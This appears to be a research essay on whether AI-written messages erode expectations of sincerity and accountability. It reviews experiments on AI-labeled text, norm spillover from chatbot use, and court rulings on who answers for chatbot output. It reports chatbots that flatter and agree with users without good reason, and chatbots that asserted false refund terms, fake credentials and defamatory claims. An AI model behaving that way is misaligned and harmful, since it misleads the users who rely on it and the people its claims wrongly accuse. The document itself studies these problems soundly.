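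All these penalties suggest that people still expect sincerity, but one study suggests that AI can also protect a sender from blame. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 399 participants, reported in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*. When a message had an AI label, participants took thanks and apologies as weaker evidence of good character, and bragging and blaming others as weaker evidence of bad character. So a woman who unfairly blames a coworker for a lost client may seem less malicious if readers know that AI helped with the email.

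Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing "the software wrote it" as an excuse. It only slightly supports the view that norms will weaken. Readers may think the email reveals less about her character and still expect her to withdraw the accusation and apologize.

More recently, University of Michigan researchers found that people are more likely to doubt the authenticity of positive AI-written messages than of negative ones (Dunn, 2026, *U-M study finds people trust AI hostility more than positivity*). That makes sense if readers consider why someone would fake a message. A person who feels no gratitude may have good reason to send a warm note, but few people gain anything by pretending to be hostile. Readers who take an AI-written accusation to be genuine should hold it against the sender, but Khadpe and colleagues found that an AI label softened their judgment. Readers may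 believe that the hostility is real but blame some of its harshness on the software. To test this, an experiment would have to ask the same people whether the hostility is genuine and how much they blame the sender.

### Judging the sender and judging the text

People can dislike a sender for using AI without thinking less of what the text says. In *The effects of perceived AI use on content perceptions* (Rae 2024), participants read news, travel advice, health information and jokes, all written by humans. Those who believed that an AI had written the text or helped write it thought less of the creator and were less satisfied, but they did not judge the content differently.

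Similarly, Hedrih (2026) found in *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* that labeling a short German text about nutrition as AI-generated barely affected how readers rated it. But this was a weak test, because only about 42 percent of readers of the labeled version reported that the text had named a source. If the label lowered ratings by 0.3 standard deviations among readers who noticed it and had no effect on the rest, the average drop would be only about 0.13, which an experiment could easily miss. A law requiring such labels might also accomplish little if many readers don't notice them.

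Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, compared relationship advice written by people and by language models, and varied what readers believed about the author. Readers rated the models' advice higher for overall quality, for understanding the other person's situation and for seeming to care. Their ratings depended mostly on the wording, and Festor and colleagues found only limited evidence that an AI label lowered the ratings.

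These results make sense if people read such texts to learn about the world, and personal messages to learn about the sender. Fiction doesn't fit this explanation well, because readers usually know nothing about the author and learn few facts from the story. Yet the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* reports that researchers there found a penalty for creative writing with an AI label in 16 experiments with 27,000 participants between March 2023 and June 2024. Participants found the work less authentic. The researchers tried changing the story's perspective, making the AI seem more human and presenting the work as a collaboration, but nothing reliably reduced the penalty. Readers of fiction apparently want to feel that a person, even a stranger, is addressing them.

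Factual messages from a particular person are the most relevant case for testimony, and the evidence on them is limited. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) found that participants trusted messages less, and were less willing to rely on them for knowledge, when AI had written them or only helped write them. This conflicts with the results on nutrition and relationship advice, unless readers treat a message from someone as that person's word and an anonymous text as something like a reference work. If they do, the manager would accept a delivery date from a chatbot but would mind getting it from a colleague who had pasted in the chatbot's answer.

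The evidence so far favors separate rules for personal messages and stories. Participants who knew about the chatbot thought much less of Alex, even though nothing in Alex's emails had proved false. On the track-record view, the penalty should disappear if a text is accurate. Informational texts fit that view better, since readers often rate them about the same whoever wrote them. But readers may never have expected an individual to vouch for such texts, so the similar ratings do not show that anyone has dropped that expectation.

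These studies also can't show whether the penalty is shrinking. Zhu and Molnar changed the messages between their two experiments, and the other researchers used different questions and kinds of participants. To detect a trend, someone would have to give the same emails to similar people every year. Alex's emails would work, as long as newer models didn't make a 2024 email seem obviously machine-written.

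### Where readers are suspicious

Some readers regularly consider whether AI made what they see. The Reddit communities r/isthisAI and r/RealOrAI exist to decide whether images, videos and other media are genuine. *The rise of AI suspicion* (De Vos, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Jaron Mink and colleagues analyzed more than 13,000 posts and 222,000 comments from the two communities. Mink had previously studied such judgments in controlled experiments, where researchers choose the examples, whereas Reddit users bring their own and argue about them in public.

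People who try to spot AI-made content are often wrong, and they mistake real content for AI more often than the reverse. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) compares the verdicts of the Reddit community r/RealOrAI with the verified answers for 285 posts, most of them images or videos. The community missed 24 of the 119 AI-made items and called 55 of the 166 real ones AI. Overall, it was right 72 percent of the time.

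Mistakes of this kind would be much more common where AI content is rare. Suppose AI made 100 of 1,000 posts, and a community judged them as accurately as r/RealOrAI did. It would catch about 80 of the AI posts and wrongly accuse about 298 of the 900 people who had posted real ones, so nearly four out of five accusations would be false. This assumes that members would be as quick to call a post AI when they rarely encounter AI content, and they might become more careful. But there is little reason to expect better results for text, since Zhu and Molnar cite several studies in which readers could hardly tell machine writing from human writing.

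A few years ago, people in ordinary online communities rarely accused each other of posting AI-made content. *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits* (2024) covers about 5.9 million posts with images in Reddit's art communities. Other users suggested that an image was AI-made on 4,375 of these posts, or about one in 1,350. The rate was nearly twice as high in communities that banned AI images as in those with no such rule. Members may have been enforcing the ban. These communities may also have attracted more AI images, since users there admitted to posting them more often.

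Writers accused of using AI can find it hard to prove that they didn't. Molnar told Dolan that some college teachers now see AI in work that may be entirely human, and that a growing number of students have sued after a college failed or expelled them over suspected AI use. In publishing, an analysis claimed that AI had written 60 percent of the popular novel *Daggermouth*. De Vos cautions that AI detection is controversial and can produce false positives. A novelist who worked alone may have only her drafts and her word as evidence. The Reuters Institute's *A human wrote this* describes how several organizations are trying to provide better evidence of how a text or image was made, using detectors and data attached to the file, and notes that this is difficult.

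Some people are trying to avoid being suspected of using AI. *Study finds people are starting to fear sounding like AI* (Hale, 2026) reports that professional content creators have this worry. If they drop a phrase because chatbots overuse it, and chatbot users edit out the same phrase, readers will have even less evidence of whether a person wrote the text. Writers who avoid such phrases also lose what was ordinary English before chatbots overused it.

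Suspicion appears to depend on whether anything brings AI to mind, which may explain why these communities are suspicious and Zhu and Molnar's participants were not. Everyone who visits r/isthisAI has already asked whether something is AI-made, and teachers have to ask it about every essay, but Alex's readers had no reason to. A small reminder may be enough to raise suspicion. In the experiments from Shenzhen and Cardiff, some participants first watched a 90-second video about the use of AI in everyday conversation. According to Lee, they were then more suspicious of a later message that showed no sign of AI, and they found it less sincere because of that suspicion. In the experiment on thank-you letters, suspicion also made them less inclined to return the sender's gratitude, which would affect even a sender who wrote every word himself.

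The lack of suspicion that Zhu and Molnar found may not last. Discovering that a colleague's apology came from a chatbot is a much more vivid reminder than a video. If this happened in most offices, people could stop taking human authorship for granted within a few years, even though their own use of AI had not made them suspicious.

People can trust one another less while still expecting the same of one another, so more suspicion would not mean that the norm had weakened. Someone who accuses a poster of passing off an AI image as his own is trying to enforce a rule. The accusations on Reddit fit the view that norms will hold, or that machines will get separate rules, better than the view that people will come to accept words nobody takes responsibility for. Members wrote 222,000 comments about the issue, which suggests that they still care about it. But these members are unusual, and readers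 who never visit such forums may not share their opinions.

Wrongful accusations could still damage the norm. A student has less reason to avoid using a chatbot if her teacher will suspect her either way. If honest writers face a 10 percent chance of punishment and chatbot users face a 15 percent chance, honesty reduces the risk by only 5 percentage points. Teachers who accuse more students less accurately may therefore deter fewer of them from using chatbots, even though they punish more.

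### What the polls measure

General polls summarized in *Media Monitor* (2026) show that Americans use AI more than they used to and have a low opinion of it. According to the Pew Research Center, half of American adults use a chatbot, more than double the share in 2023, and a quarter use one every day. Yet more adults expect AI to affect them badly than well, and young people are the most pessimistic. A Stanford report found that AI products make more than half of people worldwide nervous.

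Pew's figure for chatbot use is the most helpful of these because it shows a change over time. It means many more readers now know from experience how easily a chatbot writes an email. Zhu and Molnar's results suggest that such experience alone does not make people suspect others. Disliking AI may matter more, since a reader who resents it has a reason to punish a colleague for using it. But a person can be nervous about AI because of her job or electricity bill and never wonder whether a chatbot wrote the emails she receives.

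Polls and experiments differ on how much AI people think others use. Zhu and Molnar's participants guessed that 32 percent of Americans used chatbots at least once a week to write or edit messages, while 38 percent of the participants had done so at least twice in the previous two weeks. They seem to have underestimated other people's use, though their guess could have been about right if online survey takers use chatbots more than most Americans. *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026) reports that people greatly overestimate how much others rely on AI compared with themselves. The findings could both be correct if people underestimate how many others use chatbots but overestimate how heavily those users rely on them.

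Setionago also reports that people generally prefer others to disclose their use of AI. This preference is closer to a norm than a general opinion about AI is, because it concerns what people want from one another. But people can prefer disclosure and still punish those who disclose, as Schilke and Reimann's participants did. A poll only about whether messages should carry labels will miss that punishment.

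None of these polls asks whether people would excuse a false claim because AI wrote it. That question would test the weakening view directly. A survey could describe a colleague who emails a customer that an order has shipped. The order has not shipped, the customer loses money, and the colleague explains that an AI system wrote the email. The survey could then ask:

- Is she as much to blame as if she had written the email herself, less to blame, or not to blame at all?
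- Out of ten people you work with, how many would accept her explanation?
- If the customer demanded an apology from her, would most of your coworkers think the demand was fair?
- Should she have checked the claim before she sent the email?

The first and last answers would show what people privately believe. The second and third would show what they expect of others, which is what makes a rule a social norm. The two could differ. If 80 percent of workers blamed the colleague but most thought their coworkers would excuse her, few would say anything, and the excuse would work even though most workers rejected it. Researchers who asked only for private opinions would wrongly conclude that the norm was still strong.

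The survey would also need a comparison group, because people may already be lenient toward someone who passes on a human assistant's mistake. Half the respondents should read that the colleague's human assistant drafted the email. If they excuse the colleague as often as those who read that AI drafted it, AI has not given senders a new excuse. The wording would have to stay the same each year. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 80 to 75 percent in the share who blame the colleague for the AI's mistake, researchers would need about 1,100 people to read the AI version in each of the two years they compare.

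## Whether habits formed with machines carry over to people

A yearly survey could show that people were becoming more willing to excuse a colleague's false claim, but not that chatbots were the cause. To test that, researchers have to give some people contact with a machine and others no contact or a different kind, then observe how both groups treat other people. Two of the four views depend on the result. Roy's prediction requires habits to carry over from machines to people, while separate rules for machines can last only if that carry-over is weak.

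### Norm leakage

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, call this kind of carry-over "norm leakage." They mean that people pick up habits of communication with AI and then use them when they talk to other people and judge them. Earlier research mostly looked at the opposite direction, in which people bring the manners they learned from one another to computers. The process that Gu and colleagues propose has four steps:

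1. A user finds that short commands work as well as polite requests, and stops bothering with politeness.
2. The chatbot complies anyway, and often flatters the user or agrees without good reason. Training on human ratings encourages this, because raters tend to prefer agreeable answers.
3. Bluntness saves time and has no cost, so it becomes a habit.
4. The user takes the habit into conversations with people, who seem difficult by comparison when they object or ask for reasons.

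The last two steps draw on research into spillover between settings. People who recycle at work, for example, are more likely to recycle at home. Spillover is more likely when two settings seem alike, and talking to a chatbot increasingly resembles talking to a person.

These steps mainly concern manners, not whether people vouch for what they say. Gu and colleagues come closer to assertion when they list willingness to justify claims among the norms that AI systems should help preserve. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how large or lasting the effects are, and that some users may practice patience rather than bluntness with a chatbot.

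### Harsher judgments

*People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment that best isolates the effect of talking to a machine. The researchers recruited 1,261 people for two studies. Each participant spent two and a half minutes working with a partner on a funny caption for a photograph. Some believed the partner was an AI, and others believed it was a person named Alex. The partner was always GPT-4, with slightly different instructions to make "Alex" sound human. Participants then rated a caption, "Im bearly full!", supposedly written by another participant named Taylor, from 1 to 10.

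Those who thought they had worked with an AI gave Taylor lower ratings. The difference was 0.24 standard deviations in the first study. In the second it was 0.24 when participants expected Taylor to see the rating and 0.21 when they did not. These effects are small. If the ratings follow bell curves and one person is picked at random from each group, the one who thought they had worked with an AI will give the lower rating about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the partner made no difference. Taylor might not notice, but a small bias could matter when hundreds of people judge someone's work.

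Tey and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations. The AI group had not seen funnier captions, according to 946 other people who rated a selection of them, and they were no more likely to suspect that Taylor was a bot. But the results don't fit norm leakage neatly. The proposed process starts with people dropping politeness, but participants were not significantly less polite to the AI than to "Alex," although they were more demanding. The effect also did not depend on how much experience people had with chatbots, though one might expect it to if a habit were building up. And no group worked alone, so the difference could mean that a few minutes with a supposed person made people kinder, not that a few minutes with a machine made them harsher.

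Harsher judgments would not necessarily weaken the norms of assertion, since a more demanding manager might insist more strongly that his staff check their claims. In an experiment from *How Human is AI?* (2026), people who had used ChatGPT wrote an email to a subordinate who admitted skipping a required test before a product launch. Those who had blamed ChatGPT for poor performance responded to this failure to check with angrier or otherwise more negative emails than those who had encouraged it to feel proud. However, only about 150 people took part, in four groups, and the researchers measured emotion rather than whether the subordinate had to make amends.

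### Less cooperation and less punishment

Other experiments used games with money at stake. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025), 4,171 people played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a partner they believed was either a bot or a human. In both cases, the partner was a simple program that always cooperated, always defected, chose at random or copied the participant's previous move. Participants then played ten more rounds with a new, human partner.

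People who had played with a known bot cooperated less with the new partner, whatever the bot had done. In the first study, this may have been because they doubted that the new partner was real. Harrell and Traeger changed how they paired people in the second study, and those who had played with a bot were no longer more suspicious than the others, but they still cooperated less. Playing with a bot multiplied the odds of cooperating by 0.74, so if 60 percent of people would cooperate after playing with a supposed human, about 53 percent would after playing with a bot.

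The first partner's behavior also affected how people treated the next one. People whose first partner had always defected began the second game cooperating about as often as those whose partner had chosen at random, but in the second study they were cooperating less by the fourth round. People whose first partner had copied their moves cooperated more with the next partner, though in the second study this effect was gone by about the fifth round. These effects were about as strong whether the first partner was a bot or a supposed human. If something similar holds for assertion, chatbots that give grounds for their claims and correct their mistakes might raise what people expect of each other. This is a guess, because the bots in these games never said anything.

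The result that most supports Roy concerns punishment. *AI-induced indifference* (Zhang, Kyung and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which participants first received an unfair share of money or tasks from either an AI or a person. In the next game, they could give up some of their own reward to punish a player who had acted selfishly. In the first experiment, 12 percent of those treated unfairly by the AI chose to punish, compared with 19 percent of those treated unfairly by a person. Punishment was much more common in later experiments, in which the second game also included a fair player, but the difference remained, at about 10 percentage points both a year before ChatGPT's release and a year after it. In the last experiment, with 1,004 people, the difference (64 against 77 percent) appeared even though the unfairness involved time and the punishment involved money.

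Zhang and colleagues explain that people blame an AI less for treating them unfairly, so they are less inclined to punish unfairness when they meet it again. Holding someone responsible for a false claim also takes a willingness to punish, since demanding an apology risks an awkward conversation. If the manager gets used to shrugging off a chatbot's mistakes, he may be less inclined to confront a colleague about hers. However, the comparison group had just been treated unfairly by a person, which could itself make people eager to punish. The experiments show a difference between the two groups, but not that contact with an AI lowered punishment below its ordinary level.

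### When machines seem human

In *AI-induced dehumanization*, Kim and McGill (2024) tested whether machines that seem to have feelings change how people see each other. Their participants did not talk to a machine. In one study, 331 people read about a virtual assistant for customer service. One version described how the assistant adapts its tone to the customer's emotions, and the other described how it summarizes the customer's details. Participants then rated a human operator on a scale from 0 (an object with no intelligence) to 100 (a mature human being). The average rating was 84 among those who had read about the emotional assistant and 88 among the rest. In the first group, 37 percent donated a 25-cent bonus to a fund for the mental health of customer service workers, compared with 50 percent in the second.

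Kim and McGill think that when a machine appears to have feelings, people mentally group it with humans, and the whole group then seems less human. In another study, participants who watched a robot dance thought less of people's humanity afterward than those who watched it do parkour. But if they also read that the robot could see X-rays and infrared light, the effect reversed, and the dancing robot made people seem more human. A clear reminder that machines are different may therefore reduce carry-over. Gu and colleagues similarly recommend that AI systems make the boundary between machines and people explicit, especially when a chatbot hands a customer over to a person.

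### Weeks instead of minutes

Habits take longer than two and a half minutes to form, so longer trials are better evidence of whether they carry over to people. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 Americans. Three groups discussed personal matters every other day with a chatbot, which affirmed one group's views, stayed neutral with another and challenged the third's. A fourth group used no chatbot. By the end, people with the affirming chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at an average of 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one, although they spent just as much time with other people.

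The drop in satisfaction seems to have come from comparing the chatbot with people rather than from habit. People who used the affirming chatbot felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives, and this narrower gap accounted for about 41 percent of the drop. In a separate study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that talking once to an affirming chatbot about a conflict did not lead users to blame the other person more than talking to a neutral chatbot did.

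Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, asked 183 people either to chat with the companion chatbot Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. They found no overall effect on social health or relationships. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison could not reliably detect a difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations, which is twice the size of the one Ibrahim and colleagues found. People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported a larger effect on their relationships, but they may differ from others in many ways, and they were judging the effect on themselves.

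| Study | Contact with a machine | What the researchers measured | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tey and colleagues | A 2.5-minute chat | Rating of a stranger's caption | Immediately afterward |
| *How Human is AI?* | A chat with ChatGPT | Negative emotion in an email to a subordinate | After the chat |
| Harrell and Traeger | Ten rounds of a game with a silent bot | Cooperation with a new partner | In the next ten rounds |
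| Zhang and colleagues | One unfair decision | Willingness to pay to punish selfishness | In the next game |
| Kim and McGill | A short video or description | Perceived humanness, treatment of employees | In the same survey |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | A chat every other day | Satisfaction with other people, time spent with them | Over three weeks |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Ten minutes or more a day | Social health and relationships | Over three weeks |

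None of these studies measured whether people still expect a speaker to be sincere, to have grounds for a claim or to answer for it. Most of the effects might fade within an hour. Tey and colleagues raise the possibility of a "cool down" period between using AI and evaluating a person, and leave the question of how long the effect lasts to later research. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* reviews the wider debate about whether rudeness to AI assistants makes people ruder to one another, and concludes that the effect is unclear.

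### Different standards for people and machines

If people judge machines by separate standards, their standards for one another might not change. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) reports two experiments, with 2,658 participants in Britain and the United States, that tested whether people have separate standards for language models acting on someone's behalf. In the British experiment, participants read about someone who divides £10 with a stranger, either personally or by leaving the decision to a language model. They rated how socially appropriate each of 11 possible splits would be. They could earn an extra 50 pence by giving the same answer as most other participants, which gave them a reason to report what they thought other people approved of rather than their own opinion.

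Participants rated an equal split as the most appropriate choice for both the person and the model. But they rated eight of the 11 splits, including the equal one, as less appropriate when the model made them. In the American experiment, the stranger could reject the offer, leaving both sides with nothing. Participants thought it more acceptable to reject a generous offer from a model than the same offer from a person. They did not think it less acceptable for a model to reject an offer on someone's behalf. People thus seem to apply much the same rule of fairness to both but to judge decisions by machines more severely. If they judged claims the same way, "the software wrote it" would be a poor excuse, because using the software would count against the sender.

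According to HERA's *NIHAI*, a project page from a network of European research funders, Kneer and Viehoff found in *The Hard Problem of AI Alignment* (2025) that people hold AI and humans to different moral standards. When fairness conflicted with the greatest overall benefit, participants were more likely to want the fair choice from an AI than from a person.

That paper belongs to NIHAI, a project led by Kneer. The University of Graz's *Norms of Assertion in linguistic Human-AI Interaction (NIHAI)* describes a plan to study, in several languages and cultures, what people expect of AI systems that talk and how they react when a system violates those expectations. The researchers also want to know whether these expectations and reactions depend on the system's role, the stakes, or how far people think the system has a mind. The project is the closest match to Kneer's earlier studies of when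 people may assert something, but according to HERA, the studies that compare chatbots with human speakers are still in preparation.

The project's other results bear on the question indirectly. Kneer, Loi and Christen compared trust in an AI with trust in a human expert of equal ability, and found that people's trust matched that ability better in some fields than in others. Kürthy and Kneer asked people what counts as fake news. Participants were more likely to call a story fake news if it was false, but also if it deceived readers about its source, sometimes even when its content was true. That fits the separate-rules view better than the track-record view.

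Holding machines to a separate standard may not prevent carry-over, however. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, people blamed the AI less than they would have blamed a person, and this leniency carried over, so they punished less afterward. Kim and McGill's finding with a robot that had X-ray vision suggests the opposite, since emphasizing how the robot differed from humans protected people's view of each other. The two findings are compatible if a sense that machines are different protects how people see one another but not how readily they confront wrongdoing. Testing this would require measuring both in the same experiment.

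### A study that could decide the matter

A decisive study would assign people at random to months of chatbot use and then measure what they expect of human speakers. It would be best to assign whole offices. If one employee in an office of twenty gets a chatbot, the other nineteen will go on demanding apologies for false claims, and he will have to go on making them. A large company that had not yet introduced a chatbot could divide its offices into three groups for six months:

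- The first group gets an ordinary chatbot for factual questions at work.
- The second gets the same chatbot, but each answer comes with its source and the name of an employee who will correct mistakes.
- The third waits until the study is over.

The waiting offices would show how attitudes were changing anyway, which Liapis and Panagopoulos stress that researchers have to separate from change that machines cause. If expectations fell only in the first group, the reason would probably be that nobody answered for the chatbot's claims. If they fell equally in the first two groups, the reason would more likely be something about using a machine at all.

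Before the study and again after three and six months, all participants would judge some human speakers. Kneer's story about Carlos, who names an airport gate on a hunch, would test whether people still expect grounds. The story about the order that had not shipped could test answerability if the colleague's excuse were changed, so that she says she was only repeating what she had heard and owes nobody an apology. This story should not mention AI, because if it did, greater leniency could mean only that people had learned how often software makes mistakes. A third story, about a salesman who praises a product he privately distrusts, would test sincerity. Participants would give their own opinion of each speaker and then earn a small bonus for correctly predicting the most common opinion in their office, as in the experiments by Niszczota and Antoniou. Using the same stories with a chatbot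 as the speaker would show whether people were developing separate rules for chatbots and people.

Participants could also bet money on another person's report of how many coins are in a jar, and then learn that he never counted them. They could pay 50 cents to take $2 from his bonus, which would show what they do when punishing him costs them money, as stories can't. In half the cases his guess would be right. On the weakening view, people with the ordinary chatbot should punish him less often, whether he was right or wrong. If track record is replacing the older expectations, they should stop punishing him when he was right but continue when he was wrong.

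The researchers should take these measurements on a Monday morning, before anyone has opened the chatbot, so that they don't mistake a passing mood for a habit. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 12 to 17 percent in the share who approve of Carlos's hunch, they would need two groups of about 775 people who don't work together. People in the same office tend to think alike, so recruiting whole offices could raise the number to about 1,500 per group, or 75 offices of 20 people. If only 60 percent of employees used the chatbot and the others were unaffected, the average rise would be 3 points instead of 5, and the study would need more than two and a half times as many people.

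A clear finding of no change would be strong evidence against the idea that using chatbots soon teaches adults to expect less of one another. It would be weaker evidence about children, who are still learning what people owe each other when they speak. Gu and colleagues consider evidence about children especially important, but researchers could hardly keep a randomly chosen group of them away from chatbots for years. They might instead compare children at schools that introduce chatbots at different ages, testing them with simple versions of the same stories.

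## Who answers for machine text

Roy is right that a language model loses nothing by making a false claim, but a company, a lawyer or an editor may lose a lot if other people treat the claim as theirs. Philosophers disagree about when such a claim counts as theirs, but courts, professional bodies and journals have had to decide, and by late 2026 they have made enough decisions to show a pattern.

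### Speaking through a tool

When a spokeswoman announces that a factory will stay open, the company has asserted it, and the workers can hold the company to its word even if she privately doubts the claim. This is a proxy assertion, one made through a spokesperson or tool, for which the person or company represented is answerable. Butlin and Viebahn doubt that current models can assert anything themselves, but they accept that people can use them to make proxy assertions.

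It is harder to say whom the tool represents. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr quotes Green and Michel's answer that it represents the engineers who designed it. But an engineer at a model company knows nothing about a particular airline's refund policy and never agreed to vouch for it. The airline is a better candidate because it put the system in front of customers for its own purposes.

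Someone who reads a machine-written draft, agrees with it and sends it has asserted what it says. If she sends it unread, she still presents its claims as her own, like a minister who signs her office's letters without reading them. No employee sees the answers a company's chatbot gives, but the company has authorized a range of answers in advance, much as a shop authorizes its clerks to quote prices, and a customer can reasonably take the company to stand by all of them.

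In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) explain why somebody has to vouch for a machine. They start from Brandom's view that asserting is an act for which the speaker must answer. If machines cannot be morally responsible for anything, as most writers on the subject agree, they cannot assert. Brandom's example is a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" at red things. A listener can infer that something red is nearby, as he could from a light sensor, but the parrot could not defend the claim. Sparrow and Flenady think a machine's output is like the parrot's squawk until a person vouches for it. People seldom notice the gap because someone, such as a manufacturer or a regulator, has usually done so already.

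When a machine's output is wrong, the person who vouched for it may reply that "the machine said so." Sparrow and Flenady, borrowing a distinction from the philosopher John McDowell, call this an attempt to escape blame rather than a justification, which would require reasons for relying on the machine. They also worry about the opposite injustice of blaming someone who never vouched for the output and could not check it.

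Sparrow and Flenady say that output nobody vouches for is worthless as evidence. That seems too strong, because someone who has watched a parrot for a month can sensibly act on its squawks. Sparrow and Flenady can reply that he is then relying on his own judgment and must answer for it himself. This point about responsibility is probably the most useful part of their argument. A manager who repeats a colleague's report can refer doubters to the colleague, but he can't refer them to anyone if he repeats a chatbot's answer that nobody vouches for.

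Löhr thinks that naming a responsible person or firm leaves part of the problem unsolved. People can describe a conversation with a chatbot only in words such as "promised" and "apologized," which imply that somebody owes something to a particular person. If a friend wrongly says that the bank is open on Sundays, she owes an explanation specifically to the person she told. Löhr imagines a household assistant that learns from its owner and fails to turn on the oven at six. The manufacturer inspects the assistant, finds no defect and replies that it is still learning. Nobody at the company controlled or could have predicted the mistake, so resenting the company seems misplaced. Löhr concludes that people must either extend the idea of responsibility to chatbots or accept that chatbots do not really speak, and prefers the first option.

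The choice of words is weak evidence for this. Drivers say that the navigation system "told" them to turn left, but they don't think it owes them an apology if the turn was wrong. A lack of detailed control doesn't usually excuse a firm either, since it answers for a careless new employee who, like the machine, is still learning. Löhr's case is more convincing for trivial errors. If an assistant is wrong about the weather and its owner gets wet, there is nobody he could sensibly complain to.

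For more serious harm, people may readily blame the user. *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* (2023) argues that someone who contributes little skill or effort deserves little credit for a good text but can be fully to blame for a harmful one, because carelessness takes no effort. Brian Earp and colleagues later tested such judgments on 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore. Participants generally gave users more credit for a good text if the model had been trained on the user's own writing, but this made little difference to blame for a harmful one. British participants blamed people who had used AI more than people who had written without it, which is some evidence that "the software wrote it" does not yet work as an excuse.

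### What chatbots tell customers

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It answered that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. According to a linked page on the same website, however, the airline did not give the discount after travel. Air Canada refused his claim, and he took it to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes.

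Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, recall Air Canada's defense that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity." The phrase was the tribunal's summary of an argument the airline had barely explained. The tribunal rejected that argument in February 2024. It found that the chatbot was part of the website, that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the website, and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate. It also found that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another. The tribunal awarded him about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. Its decisions do not bind other courts, so the case matters mainly as an example.

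A German appeal court reached a similar result in May 2026 after hearing a much fuller defense. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW had sued a cosmetic clinic managed by two doctors who call themselves Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. When asked whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the clinic's chatbot answered yes, and in further answers it gave them two specialist titles that do not exist in Germany. The clinic replied that it had never made such a claim on its website and that a contractor had trained the chatbot only on the clinic's own, correct material. It added that the system worked autonomously, that nobody could trace how it had reached its answer, and that the public knows AI makes mistakes.

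The Higher Regional Court of Hamm held that the chatbot's answers were the clinic's own business conduct. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had already treated contracts assembled by software as the conduct of the company that offered the software, although no employee decided what went into each contract. The judges in Hamm saw no important difference between the two cases. Their best evidence that the clinic had control was that, after the complaint, it quickly had the chatbot reprogrammed with a new instruction and a filter for the word "specialist." The court ordered the clinic to stop making the claims and to pay the association 260 euros in costs. The judgment was not yet final in June, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), and the clinic may appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots*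 (2026) treats this case and Moffatt's as early signs that judges will apply the same standards to chatbots as to ordinary web pages.

### False claims about other people

Defamation is a harder test, because the person harmed is not the company's customer. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, decided the most thoroughly reasoned case so far. When a user typed a publishing house's name into Google, Google suggested the German word for "scam" as a search term. For that search, Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above the links, began with "Yes" and described subscription traps and frequent changes of name. The summary conflated the publisher with unrelated companies, and the first source it cited, a law firm's article, did not mention the publisher.

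The court treated the claims in the overview as Google's own, because the overview had its own wording and structure and contained claims that were in none of the linked pages. It rejected Google's argument that the company merely displayed other people's information and so had to act only when notified of an obvious violation. Google could also have compared the overview with its sources. The publisher had complained on February 2, and a similar text still appeared eight days later. The judges added that Google's approach might leave victims with nobody to sue, because the owners of the linked pages had not made the false claims and Google would have to act only on obvious violations.

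Google also argued that users know they must check what AI tells them. The court answered that authors are normally still liable for statements readers can check, just as a newspaper is liable for a misleading headline even if the article corrects it. It also noted that the overviews would be much less useful if everyone treated them as unreliable and checked every link. The court prohibited most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each violation. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google intends to appeal.

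Other German courts have reasoned similarly. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, lists rulings from Frankfurt and Hamburg alongside those from Hamm and Munich and says they converge. In the Hamburg case, Grok, a chatbot on the social network X, had falsely stated that a German association received government money. According to the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026), the ruling holds operators liable for publicly accessible false statements.

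American plaintiffs have found it harder. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) reviews the first major decision. A journalist named Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit about gun rights, and after several failed attempts it invented an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money. Walters sued in Georgia, and in May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI on three independent grounds. The court found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position, who had seen repeated warnings and soon concluded that the output was false, would not have taken it as fact, that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and that he could not show any harm for which he could recover money.

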